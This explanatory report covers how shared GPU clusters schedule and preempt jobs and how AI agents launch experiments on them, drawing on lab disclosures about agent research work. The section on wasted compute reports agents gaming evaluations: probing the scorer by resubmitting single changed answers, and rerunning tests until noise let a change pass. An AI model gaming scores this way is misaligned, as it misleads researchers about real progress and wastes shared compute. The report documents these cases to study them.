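Searching for gaps also takes time, so Slurm limits the search. By default, it plans one day ahead and considers up to 100 waiting jobs in each backfill round. NERSC, an American national computing centre, limits the search to the first 100 jobs for each combination of user, account and service class. A job beyond these limits might fit a gap and still not start, because the scheduler hasn't checked it yet.

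### Borrowing idle quota

A strict quota would leave a team's chips idle whenever the team had nothing to run, so most systems let other teams borrow them. In an example from Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas*, a team owns nine processor cores and can borrow up to six more when other teams in its group have idle cores, for a maximum of 15. Administrators can also limit how much a team lends.

Borrowed capacity may need its own sharing rule. An example in Kueue's *Cohort* gives one organisation a weight of 0.75 and another 0.25, and their use of the common resources moves towards that split when both want more. OpenAI's looser arrangement in 2021 allowed some low-priority jobs to run on any team's machines, so teams could use each other's idle capacity without much coordination.

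OpenAI ran placeholder jobs on idle machines. Without them, its software would have returned the machines to the cloud provider, and getting them back took time. The placeholders had low priority, so the scheduler could evict them as soon as real work arrived.

### Stopping jobs that are already running

A scheduler preempts, or stops, running jobs when a team wants back the chips it has lent out, or when an urgent job needs chips that ordinary jobs are using. Kueue's *Preemption* describes how it chooses which jobs to stop. When a team reclaims its quota, Kueue looks first at jobs from teams that are borrowing, then at those with the lowest priority, and then at those that started most recently. It picks jobs in this order until the new one fits, then goes back through its picks in reverse and spares any job it doesn't need to stop.

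Kueue can also preempt jobs for fairness, letting a team with waiting jobs displace other teams' jobs until it has its fair share of the borrowable resources. This could interrupt someone's 12-hour experiment partway through. Kueue's other fairness method, which uses the adjustable half-life, only affects which job starts next and never evicts a running one, according to Red Hat. A recent version of Kueue adds an experimental option for administrators to write their own preemption rules, for instance for a job that needs machines close together on the network.

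One preemption can cause others. In Borg, a high-priority task could push out one with slightly lower priority, which could push out one slightly lower still, and so on. Google stopped most of this by forbidding production tasks to preempt each other. A preempted task went back into the queue and restarted elsewhere if it could. A task could be set up to receive a warning, to give it time to save its work, but the warning arrived only about 80% of the time.

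Kokolis and colleagues provide the best public figures on how these rules work in practice in AI research. They analysed 11 months of records from two Meta clusters, one with 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips and one with 8,000. The records covered 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours, or roughly 38 GPU-hours per job. The learning-rate test, at 768 GPU-hours, would have used about 20 times the average.

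The average is misleading, however, because most jobs were tiny. More than 90% used less than one eight-GPU server, and together they took less than 10% of the GPU time. Jobs with 256 or more GPUs took 66% of the time on the larger cluster and 52% on the smaller one. Job counts therefore understate how much of the clusters' computing power went to large runs.

Meta protected every job from preemption for its first two hours, so that even the lowest-priority work could make some progress, and ended any job still running after seven days. On the larger cluster, 10% of jobs ended in preemption, while about 60% completed and 24% failed because the program returned an error.

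Under these rules, if the learning-rate test started at two in the morning, the scheduler could not stop it before four. Suppose the scheduler stopped it at one in the afternoon, an hour before the end. If the researcher's code saved its state every hour, which Kokolis and colleagues found typical for larger jobs, the team would lose half an hour of work on average, or 32 GPU-hours. If the code saved nothing, the team would lose all 704 GPU-hours used since the test started.

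Hardware faults made preemption worse. Large jobs usually had high priority, and when one crashed, Slurm automatically requeued it, so it could displace small jobs when it restarted. One job with 1,024 GPUs crashed and restarted 35 times, causing 548 preemptions. The scheduler was following a sensible priority rule, but its administrators probably hadn't anticipated a job that kept crashing. On the larger cluster, these kinds of preemptions accounted for 16% of all computing work lost to hardware failures.

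### Charging the account

Slurm charges each job to an account, and the charge counts toward U the next time the scheduler ranks that account's jobs. Slurm bases the charge on the resources a job holds, however well the job uses them. If a job reserves 64 chips and leaves half of them idle, Slurm still charges the account for all 64.

By default, Slurm counts only processor time, which can badly understate how much of a machine a job ties up. On a machine with 16 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory, a job that requests one core and 60 gigabytes leaves almost no memory for anyone else, but Slurm counts only the single core. Administrators can fix this by giving each resource a weight. In SchedMD's example, each core counts as 1 unit and each gigabyte as 0.25, so this job counts as 1 + 15 = 16 units. Under the same weights, a job that takes all 16 cores and 60 gigabytes would count as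 31, although it too occupies just one machine. Slurm therefore also offers an option to count only the resource with the highest weighted total on the machine, which brings the second job down to 16.

Administrators of an AI cluster also have to set how much each GPU counts toward a team's usage. If they forget, a team could use hundreds of GPUs and barely affect its fair share.

### Fairness with more than one resource

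*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to schedule jobs that need different resources, such as memory and processors, without using prices to compare them. The scheduler calculates what fraction of the cluster's total of each resource a user holds. The resource with the largest fraction is the user's dominant resource, and that fraction is their dominant share. The scheduler always gives the next task to the user with the smallest dominant share.

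Ghodsi and colleagues illustrate this with a cluster of 9 processor cores and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 core and 4 gigabytes, which is 1/9 of the cores and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is dominant. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 cores and 1 gigabyte, so cores are dominant, at 1/3 per task. If user 1 happens to go first, the scheduler proceeds like this:

| Step | Who gets a task | User 1's dominant share | User 2's dominant share | Cores left | Memory left |
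|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User 1 | 2/9 | 0 | 8 | 14 GB |
| 2 | User 2 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 13 GB |
| 3 | User 1 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 9 GB |
| 4 | User 2 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 1 | 8 GB |
| 5 | User 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 4 GB |

Each user ends up with two thirds of the resource that matters most to them and can run more tasks than with half of the cluster. With half, user 1 would have 9 gigabytes, enough for two tasks, and user 2 would have 4.5 cores, enough for one.

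Dominant resource fairness also removes a reason to lie, because users cannot increase their allocation by exaggerating their needs. Ghodsi and colleagues give real cases of users who gamed a scheduler. At a search company that reserved machines for users who kept them busy enough, some users ran pointless loops to raise their utilisation. A market would not remove the incentive to lie. If the two users in the example started with equal claims on everything and traded, user 2 would get about 55% of the cores, but could raise this to 60% by pretending that each task needed 2 gigabytes instead of 1.

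In an AI lab where GPUs are every team's dominant resource, dominant resource fairness just equalises the number of GPUs each team gets. It makes more difference when some teams prepare data, which can take a great deal of memory and few or no GPUs, on the same cluster where others train models. Kueue's fair sharing uses the method for whatever teams borrow above their own quotas, according to Kueue's *Releases*. Verma and colleagues thought Google had less need of the method because quotas already limited what each user could request.

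### The value of an experiment

None of these rules depends on the question a job is meant to answer. If the researcher accidentally resubmitted last month's run, with the old schedule and the same 64 chips, Slurm would give it the same priority as the new test.

The service class is the closest thing to a judgement of a job's worth, but a person has to set it. Kokolis and colleagues say that project allocations and service classes were major factors in which jobs ran on Meta's clusters. Both reflect a view of which projects matter, usually formed weeks or months before anyone thought of the particular experiment. Experiments within a project can have the same service class even when some are much better conceived than others.

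The usual measures of a cluster's performance don't show whether its jobs were useful. Meta's two clusters were busy 83% and 85% of the time on average, which is high, but those figures include time spent on useless runs. Meta's engineers also tracked productive running time, excluding things like restarts and repeated work, but a run with a subtle bug in its data would still count as productive as long as it didn't crash. Slurm's "completed" label means only that the program ended without reporting an error.

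Dean and Larsen's proposed compute log would record the purpose of each workload, which the scheduler cannot determine on its own. Someone would have to write the purpose down, and someone else might have to check it. The standard Slurm factors also don't distinguish between jobs written by people and jobs written by agents, though an administrator could add a term that does.

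## How an AI agent launches and manages experiments

An agent submits jobs with the same commands a researcher types, so the scheduler applies the same quotas, priorities and time limits. The researcher with the learning-rate test waited until the afternoon for a result, wrote to the team and then thought about what to try next. But an agent can submit its next test within a minute of reading the last result, and it can keep doing so for days.

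Several organisations have published runs of this kind in enough detail to follow. Most of these organisations sell AI models, computing power or cluster software, and they chose which runs to describe, so many failures probably went unpublished.

### The steps of the loop

If an agent takes over the learning-rate test, it repeats the loop below. Each step depends on something a person has already set up.

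| Step | What the agent does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Reads the goal, the rules and earlier results | Written instructions and a record of past runs |
| Propose | Suggests keeping the learning rate high for longer | A baseline and a score to improve |
| Edit | Changes the schedule in the training script | Permission to change that file, but not the scoring code |
| Request | Asks for 64 chips for 12 hours | An account with quota, and a spending limit |
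| Submit and wait | Sends the job, then prepares the next one | A time limit for the job and another for its own session |
| Read the logs | Finds the final error, or the cause of a crash | Access to the job's output |
| Keep or discard | Compares the result with last month's run | A rule for how large a difference counts |
| Repeat | Adds the result to the record and starts again | A rule for when to stop |

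The agent's session has a time limit separate from those of its experiments. Anthropic's sample script for running Claude Code, its coding agent, on a Slurm cluster requests one GPU for 48 hours. Experiments that the agent submitted as separate jobs continue after that, but nobody reads their results until someone starts a new session. The agent also needs a written record within a session, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and, in a long run, loses access to early results that it hasn't saved to a file.

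An agent that runs experiments incurs costs for both chips and calls to its own model. In *What happens when Claude Code gets an experiment tracker*, a demonstration by the cloud company Lambda, an agent ran 468 experiments in about two and a half days. The model calls cost roughly $1,200, while the chips cost nothing extra because they would otherwise have been idle. Lambda limited the agent to eight jobs at a time in a preemptible queue. This protected colleagues' more urgent work but did not limit spending on model calls, which needs a separate cap.

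### Autoresearch on one chip and on sixteen

The simplest well-known version of the loop is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. It has three files. The first prepares the data and scores the model, and the agent can't change it. The second is the training script, the only file the agent edits. The third contains a person's instructions on what the agent may change, how to judge a result and when to keep a change.

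Each experiment trains a small language model for five minutes on one chip. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version. In *Autonomous ML research loop with Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Belio, 2026), the agent ran 198 experiments in 24 hours, kept 29 of the changes and improved the score by 2.3%.

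With one chip, the agent spends most of its time waiting. In March 2026 the team behind SkyPilot, an open-source tool that launches jobs on many clouds and clusters, gave Claude Code 16 chips for about eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results, and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974. At the prices SkyPilot assumed, the chips cost about $260 and the model calls $9, whereas Lambda spent more on model calls than on chips.

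The extra chips changed how the agent searched. With one chip, it would have tried one change at a time, keeping or dropping each before moving on. With 16, it ran 10 to 13 experiments at once. In one five-minute wave, it tested six model widths and saw that wider models did better up to a point. SkyPilot's own figures show an improvement of 0.022 from the first phase of tuning and only 0.004 from the phase that found the wider model, although SkyPilot says the wider model mattered more than all the earlier optimizer tuning combined.

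Thirteen of the chips were Nvidia H100s and three were H200s, which are faster. Nobody had told the agent about the difference, but it noticed that the same script scored about 0.005 better on an H200 because it completed more training steps in five minutes. The agent then began to screen ideas on the cheaper H100s and rerun the best two or three on H200s.

The second test caught some errors. One setting, the level to which the learning rate falls by the end of training, sometimes looked better at 0.03 than at 0.05 on an H100 but always did worse on an H200. SkyPilot thinks this is because a longer run benefits from a higher learning rate near the end. The hardware also makes the total improvement of 0.029 harder to interpret, because SkyPilot reports one of the late scores, 0.975, as an H200 result but doesn't specify which chip ran the baseline. If the baseline ran on an H100, about 0.005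 of the improvement could have come from the chip.

SkyPilot estimates that a single chip would have needed about 72 hours to reach the score that 16 chips reached in eight. The 16 chips were about nine times as fast, but they used 128 GPU-hours instead of about 72. A lab in a hurry might accept that, but a team close to its quota might prefer to wait three days.

### Sharing results between workers

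Meta's researchers found that a parallel search can also use fewer GPU-hours, as long as the workers learn from one another. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with eight workers, each an AI agent with its own H200 GPU. The researchers tested it on 30 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a task. The score is a percentile rank, from 0 for last place on the contest's leaderboard to 100 for first.

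A central program keeps a list of every candidate solution and its score. When a worker becomes free, the program picks a candidate for it to improve or, 15% of the time, two to combine. If there are n candidates and candidate i has rank rᵢ, with 1 the best, the chance of picking it is:

p(i) = (n − rᵢ + 1)^(1/T) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all candidates

T controls how strongly the program favours the top candidates. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set it at 0.2, which raises each term to the fifth power. With five candidates, the best one has a 71% chance of being chosen, the second 23%, and the last two less than 1% combined. Most of the computing time therefore goes to improving the top candidates, but the program occasionally picks a weaker one.

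The workers are asynchronous, meaning that each gets a new task as soon as it finishes the last. A worker whose training run takes several hours doesn't hold up the other seven. No execution can last more than nine hours, so a stalled program can't occupy a chip indefinitely.

With Google's Gemini 3.1 as the underlying model, the system reached an average percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours. The best competing agent scored 72.7 but used far fewer chips. Running the system for two more days used another 384 GPU-hours per contest and raised its score only to 83.1.

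For the older Gemini 3.0, Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the average score P after t hours with N workers:

P = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

The formula matches the measured scores only if its logarithms are base 10. A team with 72 GPU-hours can use it to decide what to request. One worker running for 72 hours should score about 63, and eight workers running for nine hours should score about 68. Eight workers also did better in direct measurements, scoring 59.9 at 24 GPU-hours compared with 56.8 for one worker, and the gap widened as the budget grew.

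The advantage disappeared in a version where the workers did not share solutions and started every attempt from scratch. Eight GPUs levelled off at the score that one GPU eventually reached alone, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe seven of the eight as effectively wasted. A dozen researchers at a lab who each start a separate agent on the same problem could therefore use a dozen times the compute and learn little more than one of them would.

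### From single-day runs to week-long ones

Agents were much less reliable on harder research tasks at the start of 2026. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took the code of five prominent machine-learning papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 then had to invent a method that beat the remaining baselines. The agent had one GPU for 12 to 24 hours and $10 to $20 for model calls. It made three attempts at each task.

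Only one of the 15 attempts beat the baseline. On average, the agent produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks, and its scores stopped improving after about nine hours. It acted impatiently, managed its time badly, relied too heavily on weak hypotheses and struggled to coordinate parallel experiments. The one successful attempt was impressive because it beat the method that the paper's human authors had published. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly erratic.

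Newer models can make progress for much longer, at least on a task with a clear score. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) covers 153 runs by 18 models. Each run had eight H200 GPUs, and the longest lasted more than eight days. The task was to train a small language model to a target error in as few steps as possible. The starting script needed 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the human solution.

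| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Claude Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the following week. The whole run used about 1,670 GPU-hours, a little more than two learning-rate tests of 768 GPU-hours each. One helpful change was a schedule that keeps the learning rate high for longer, which is the idea behind the invented test.

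The exact ranking is less reliable than the large gaps. Two runs of the same model typically ended the first day 54 steps apart, while Opus 5 and Kimi K3 finished only 10 steps apart. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising, so the table shows models at their best. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 is far too large to be explained by variation between runs or by this selection.

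No run produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, all similar to ones already in the literature. The stronger models were better mainly at running experiments. They tested borderline results from three random starting points instead of one, and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. They also went back to ideas that had failed earlier. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting after other parts of its script had changed.

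The change since *ResearchGym* is therefore partly due to the difference in tasks. A training race returns a clear number after every run, whereas *ResearchGym* asked for new methods in five fields. But the gap between older and newer models on Prime Intellect's single task shows that agents have also become much better at using a long compute allocation.

### Nine agents on a safety problem

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment gave agents a problem closer to a lab's own research. It is the test of whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, in which people chose the problem and agents designed the experiments. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

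PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The student is the stronger model after it has learned from the weak one, the teacher. The ceiling is the score the student would reach if it learned from correct answers instead. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

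In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using a total of 800 hours of agent time. The compute and model calls cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and shared findings and code with the others. The researchers kept the important logs outside the sandboxes so that an agent couldn't delete them by accident.

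The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the people only tuned earlier methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. Performance on new data is a fairer check. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics data and 0.47 on new coding data, which was still twice the human baseline for coding.

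Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. The record-setting method, which reached 0.97, was a different one and may or may not work at that scale.

Besides the problem and the score, people gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. In a comparison group without assigned directions, the agents quickly settled on a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. In less formal tests during development, however, agents did worse when Wen and colleagues gave more detailed instructions, either by prescribing a fixed sequence of steps or by having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance. Agents without fixed steps tended to test the central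 assumption using little compute before running full training.

### How agents waste compute

An agent can often improve its score without making progress on the research question. In Anthropic's experiment, agents had to judge whether pieces of code were correct, using a weak model's opinions. Some ran the code to see whether it worked. Others changed one answer at a time and resubmitted the whole set, and the change in score revealed the correct label. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions suppressed them only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours, which is too few for normal research.

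Luck can mislead an agent even when it isn't cheating. If a useless change has a one-in-twenty chance of passing a test, an agent that tries 100 of them will almost certainly see at least one pass. In Prime Intellect's earlier runs, some models exploited this by adjusting the number of samples until they passed. The later study therefore required eight training runs from fixed starting points, and a locked script checked the average. This cut a useless change's chance of passing to about one in a thousand, which still means a nearly 10% chance of at least one false result over 100 attempts.

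Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured how much compute agents can waste when their scores are unreliable. When the agents chose their own test data and reported their own results, their average rank was 56.8 after one day and 56.3 after three, so the extra 384 GPU-hours per contest brought no improvement. With fixed test data that the agents couldn't see, the average rank rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same two days. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement in the first setup mostly to lucky data splits and bugs. A bug that produces a perfect score is especially harmful because no later solution can beat it.

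A more gradual problem is drift, where an agent pursues something slightly different from what its user wanted. A person who starts autoresearch presumably wants a training script that works well in general, but the score depends on how much a model learns in five minutes. SkyPilot's agent therefore rejected deeper models, which didn't have time to complete enough steps. After discovering the faster chips, the agent wrote that the real contest was on the H200s. This was a sensible way to get a lower score, but a person might have preferred to compare scripts fairly by fixing the number of steps.

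Agents also throw away good ideas. Prime Intellect found that weaker models abandoned whole families of methods after one unlucky run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own scaling bugs. The opposite mistake is repeating a failed test, which is hard to avoid without a good record. Prime Intellect's better agents repeated old tests when they had a reason, such as a change elsewhere in the script that might alter the result.

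Delegating work to helper agents can add confusion. In one of Prime Intellect's runs, an agent found that its code had changed unexpectedly and suspected a helper it had started. An unexplained edit like this could spoil any experiment that uses the same files. Prime Intellect's published traces also include instructions for helpers to analyse only, without editing files or launching runs.

Some computing time is wasted while no experiment is running. SkyPilot's 16 chips were available for 128 GPU-hours, but its 700 valid experiments, at five minutes each, account for only 58. Even if all 910 submissions had run for the full five minutes, they would have used 76. The rest went on things like setting up machines and waiting for the agent to decide what to do next. *AIRA2* gives each worker a dedicated chip for the whole run to avoid complicated scheduling, so the chip sits idle while the agent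 is only planning or writing code. Modal, a cloud company that promotes paying only for compute in use, reports that an agent on its service ran 113 experiments in 15 hours with 238 GPU-hours. That averages about 16 chips, but the agent didn't have to hold 16 throughout.

Finally, an agent may keep running experiments after they stop producing much improvement. SkyPilot's agent, which had instructions to continue until someone stopped it, made about three quarters of its total improvement in its first 200 experiments and almost none in its last 200. Those last experiments cost roughly $60, but doing the same with 64-chip jobs would use up a team's quota very quickly.

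### Rules for agents on Harvard's cluster

The Kempner Institute's instructions to its users address several of these problems. The main control is Claude Code's permission mode, a setting that determines what an agent can do without asking.

| Mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Manual | The agent asks before it edits files or runs commands that change anything |
| Auto-accept edits | The agent edits and even deletes files inside the project without asking |
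| Plan | The agent investigates and proposes a plan but edits nothing |
| Auto | The agent works without routine questions while a second AI system blocks risky actions |
| Don't ask | The agent does only what the user has allowed in advance, and refuses the rest |

The Kempner Institute recommends manual mode for a user's first sessions. But new interactive sessions start in auto mode where it is available, so a user who doesn't change the settings may supervise the agent less than the institute advises. The institute also tells users not to use the option that skips all permission checks. Anthropic recommends that option only on isolated machines without internet access, and Harvard's compute nodes are connected to the internet.

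A long overnight run needs different preparation because nobody is there to answer the agent's questions. The Kempner Institute tells users to run such an agent as a batch job and to decide beforehand what it may do. Another page of its handbook, *Agentic AI in Research*, recommends that every loop have a budget and a stopping criterion. Prime Intellect's agents started with the instruction never to stop or ask for input. That is reasonable on machines reserved for one experiment, but on a shared cluster it would break Harvard's rule against unbounded job submission.

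Users must sign in to the agent through Harvard rather than with a personal account or key. They must also monitor their fair share, because the agent works on the cluster under their identity and its poor experiments count against them and the account.

Data rules restrict agents further. Without a special agreement between the school and the provider, users may give a cloud-based agent only public or made-up data. Most unpublished research code and results at Harvard are classified as more sensitive, so many projects first need permission to show the agent their code. A frontier lab that runs its own model on its own machines doesn't have to send its code to an outside company.

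Other universities have different rules for agents. CHTC, a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wants agents to help prepare and troubleshoot jobs rather than run the scientific work directly, and it warns against letting them check the queue in rapid loops. RCAC, Purdue University's research computing centre, requires any substantial computation by an agent to go through Slurm, with time limits. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* counts a coding assistant as an agent once it can independently run commands or submit jobs.

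Software enforces only some of these rules. Claude Code applies the permission mode that the user selects, and Slurm ends a job at its time limit whether a person or an agent submitted it. The Kempner Institute tells users not to leave reserved GPUs idle, but by default Slurm doesn't take back a GPU that an agent has reserved and left unused. Somebody has to notice and release it.

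## How much research work AI agents do inside the labs

The agents in published demonstrations had between one and sixteen chips. Outsiders depend on what the companies choose to report about agents on the labs' own clusters. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each disclosed something about how much of its research work is done by agents. Each measured something different, so the figures can't be ranked.

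### Five ways to count an agent's work

A lab can count the hours its agents run, the tokens they process, the code they write, the jobs they submit, or the GPU-hours used by the experiments they choose. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and AI companies charge customers by the token.

These quantities can differ enormously for the same agent. Suppose three agents work at a lab overnight. The first runs the learning-rate test, after a short trial on one chip. The second rewrites the software that loads training data. The third tries 200 settings of a tiny model, each for five minutes on one chip. Invented but plausible totals might look like this:

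| Agent's task | Hours of active work | Tokens, at customer prices | Lines of code | Jobs | GPU-hours of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate test | 1 | $5 | 30 | 2 | 768 |
| Data-loading software | 10 | $300 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 small settings | 8 | $20 | 200 | 200 | 17 |

The second agent worked the most hours, used the most tokens and wrote the most code, but it ran no experiments. The third submitted 100 times as many jobs as the first but used about 2% as many GPU-hours. Real runs vary just as widely. Lambda's agent ran about half as many experiments as SkyPilot's but spent over 100 times as much on model calls.

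Choosing an experiment is also different from submitting it. If the researcher designs the learning-rate test and tells an agent to launch it, the researcher has decided how to use the 768 GPU-hours. The agent makes that decision if the researcher only asks for a lower error and the agent thinks of the schedule.

Hours and tokens still matter for the compute budget, because a lab's agents run on its own chips. But these figures measure what the agents themselves use, and a lab could double both without giving agents any say over experiments.

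### OpenAI's usage figures

As of mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents ran for less total time than its staff worked.

OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays per eight-hour human workday equal 24.8 agent-hours, including the time of helper agents that other agents start. That is only slightly more than one agent running 24 hours a day for each person. In practice the work is less evenly spread, and OpenAI reports that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once.

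Agent-hours are also a poor measure of output. An agent may write in ten minutes what would take a person a day, or spend ten hours looking for a bug that doesn't exist. The 3.1 figure therefore doesn't mean that agents do three quarters of the research.

Agent use varies widely among OpenAI's researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of model calls a day at API prices, which are what OpenAI charges outside developers. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The data cover most of their agent use.

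At the chip prices Denain and Wu assumed, $7,000 would pay for three to six learning-rate tests. OpenAI's actual cost is probably lower than $7,000, because API prices normally include a margin. But the $7,000 excludes the cost of the chips that the agents' experiments use. A researcher whose agents use $600 worth of model calls could be running no experiments, or experiments that take thousands of GPU-hours.

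Udinmwen reported in November that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. The August figure of $7,000 was the cutoff for the top tenth, so the two figures don't show that use tripled.

OpenAI's closest proxy for the number of jobs is the number of experiments per active experimenter, which in August 2026 reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI points out that it also had much more compute than in 2025. People with more chips would presumably have run more experiments even without agents.

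Every experiment also counts the same, regardless of size. On Meta's clusters, most jobs were small, and these small jobs used little of the GPU time. If OpenAI's experiments are distributed similarly, agents could have produced a record number of small tests while barely changing how the company used most of its chips. A count per experimenter also doesn't distinguish the tests people planned from those their agents thought of.

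### What OpenAI's agents do and how often they succeed

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens into Epoch AI's six phases of research work. Every kind of activity grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring training runs have grown noticeably since then. High-level planning remained a very small part of the agents' output.

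That last result is only weak evidence that people still make the important choices, because tokens are a poor measure of influence. Choosing an experiment may take one sentence, while the code for it takes thousands of words, so an agent could choose every experiment for a month and use very few planning tokens.

Some of OpenAI's evidence comes from how often researchers ask other people for help. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Questions also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they moved. This is good evidence that agents took over troubleshooting, which used to delay experiments. Faster troubleshooting should mean that more jobs reach the queue.

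OpenAI estimated success rates by using an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. The company grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI published an update on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the new estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

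| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The November percentages are shares of all tasks in a group, whereas the September figure was a share of successful tasks only. If agents attempted 100 tasks and succeeded at 35 alone and 45 with help, they would have completed 35% of all tasks unaided, and 56% of the 80 successes would have needed help. OpenAI's two statements cover different periods, but both could therefore be true of the same month.

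The improvement over seven months is large, but it was measured on real work rather than a fixed test. Researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate and how to describe them, which would raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same. They may also have started to delegate harder tasks, which would lower it. Leaving out tasks with an uncertain outcome probably inflates the success rate, because agents tend to struggle with research that has no clear right answer.

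An unaided success is also weak evidence of who chose the task. Someone had to give the agent the two-to-four-hour assignment, and OpenAI counts repeating an earlier experiment well as a success if the researcher asked for that.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's main figure is its R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, which estimates what share of the company's AI research and development its own model, Claude, does.

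According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It organised them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then looked into how people did each kind of task and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model assigned each kind of task an automation level on a scale Epoch AI had proposed.

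The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At the low levels AI only assists. At AL3 it collaborates with a person, and at AL4 it "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so between 64% and 74% must have been at AL3.

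For the learning-rate test, AL3 might mean that the researcher and Claude write the script together and discuss the error curve. At AL4, the researcher might ask Claude to find out whether a later drop in the learning rate helps, then check the result once Claude has finished. The researcher still chooses the question, so people could have picked every research question at Anthropic in August, even in the 26% of work that Claude led.

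The jump from less than 1% to 26% also depends on where the boundary between AL3 and AL4 is set. A task adds nothing to the figure until it reaches AL4, and then it counts in full. If many tasks crossed that boundary within a few months, the change would look sudden even if Claude's contribution to each had grown steadily. The increase is still striking, because it means people handed over the main part of a lot of work in half a year.

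A sample drawn from written records may also miss some human work. Agents log everything they do, but two researchers who decide over lunch to drop an experiment may leave no record. The sample could therefore understate the human share of the "decide" phase.

The more obvious problem is that Anthropic uses Claude to rate Claude. 박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean guide to the disclosure, says an outside check would need a test of the rating model by a third party or another company's model, and a common method across companies. Without a common method, OpenAI couldn't produce a figure comparable to the 26%.

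Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 agents were active at once on its most heavily used internal platform. Its monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions in August. The agent count does not show how much work each agent does, because an agent reading a log file counts the same as one directing a 1,000-chip training run.

### Google DeepMind's statement

In the most direct statement about agents and compute, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November 2026 that agents control part of the company's compute and run experiments for the next version of Gemini. He did not say how much of the compute they control.

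Even a small share would be a lot of computing. One per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to DeepMind would be enough to run the learning-rate test nearly 500 times a day, and ten per cent would be enough for nearly 5,000. The statement is consistent with either share.

"Control" is vague too. An agent might be free to use a fixed set of chips on one problem, as SkyPilot's was, while people decide when to take them back. Or it might set budgets for others by moving chips between projects, a job that senior staff do at OpenAI.

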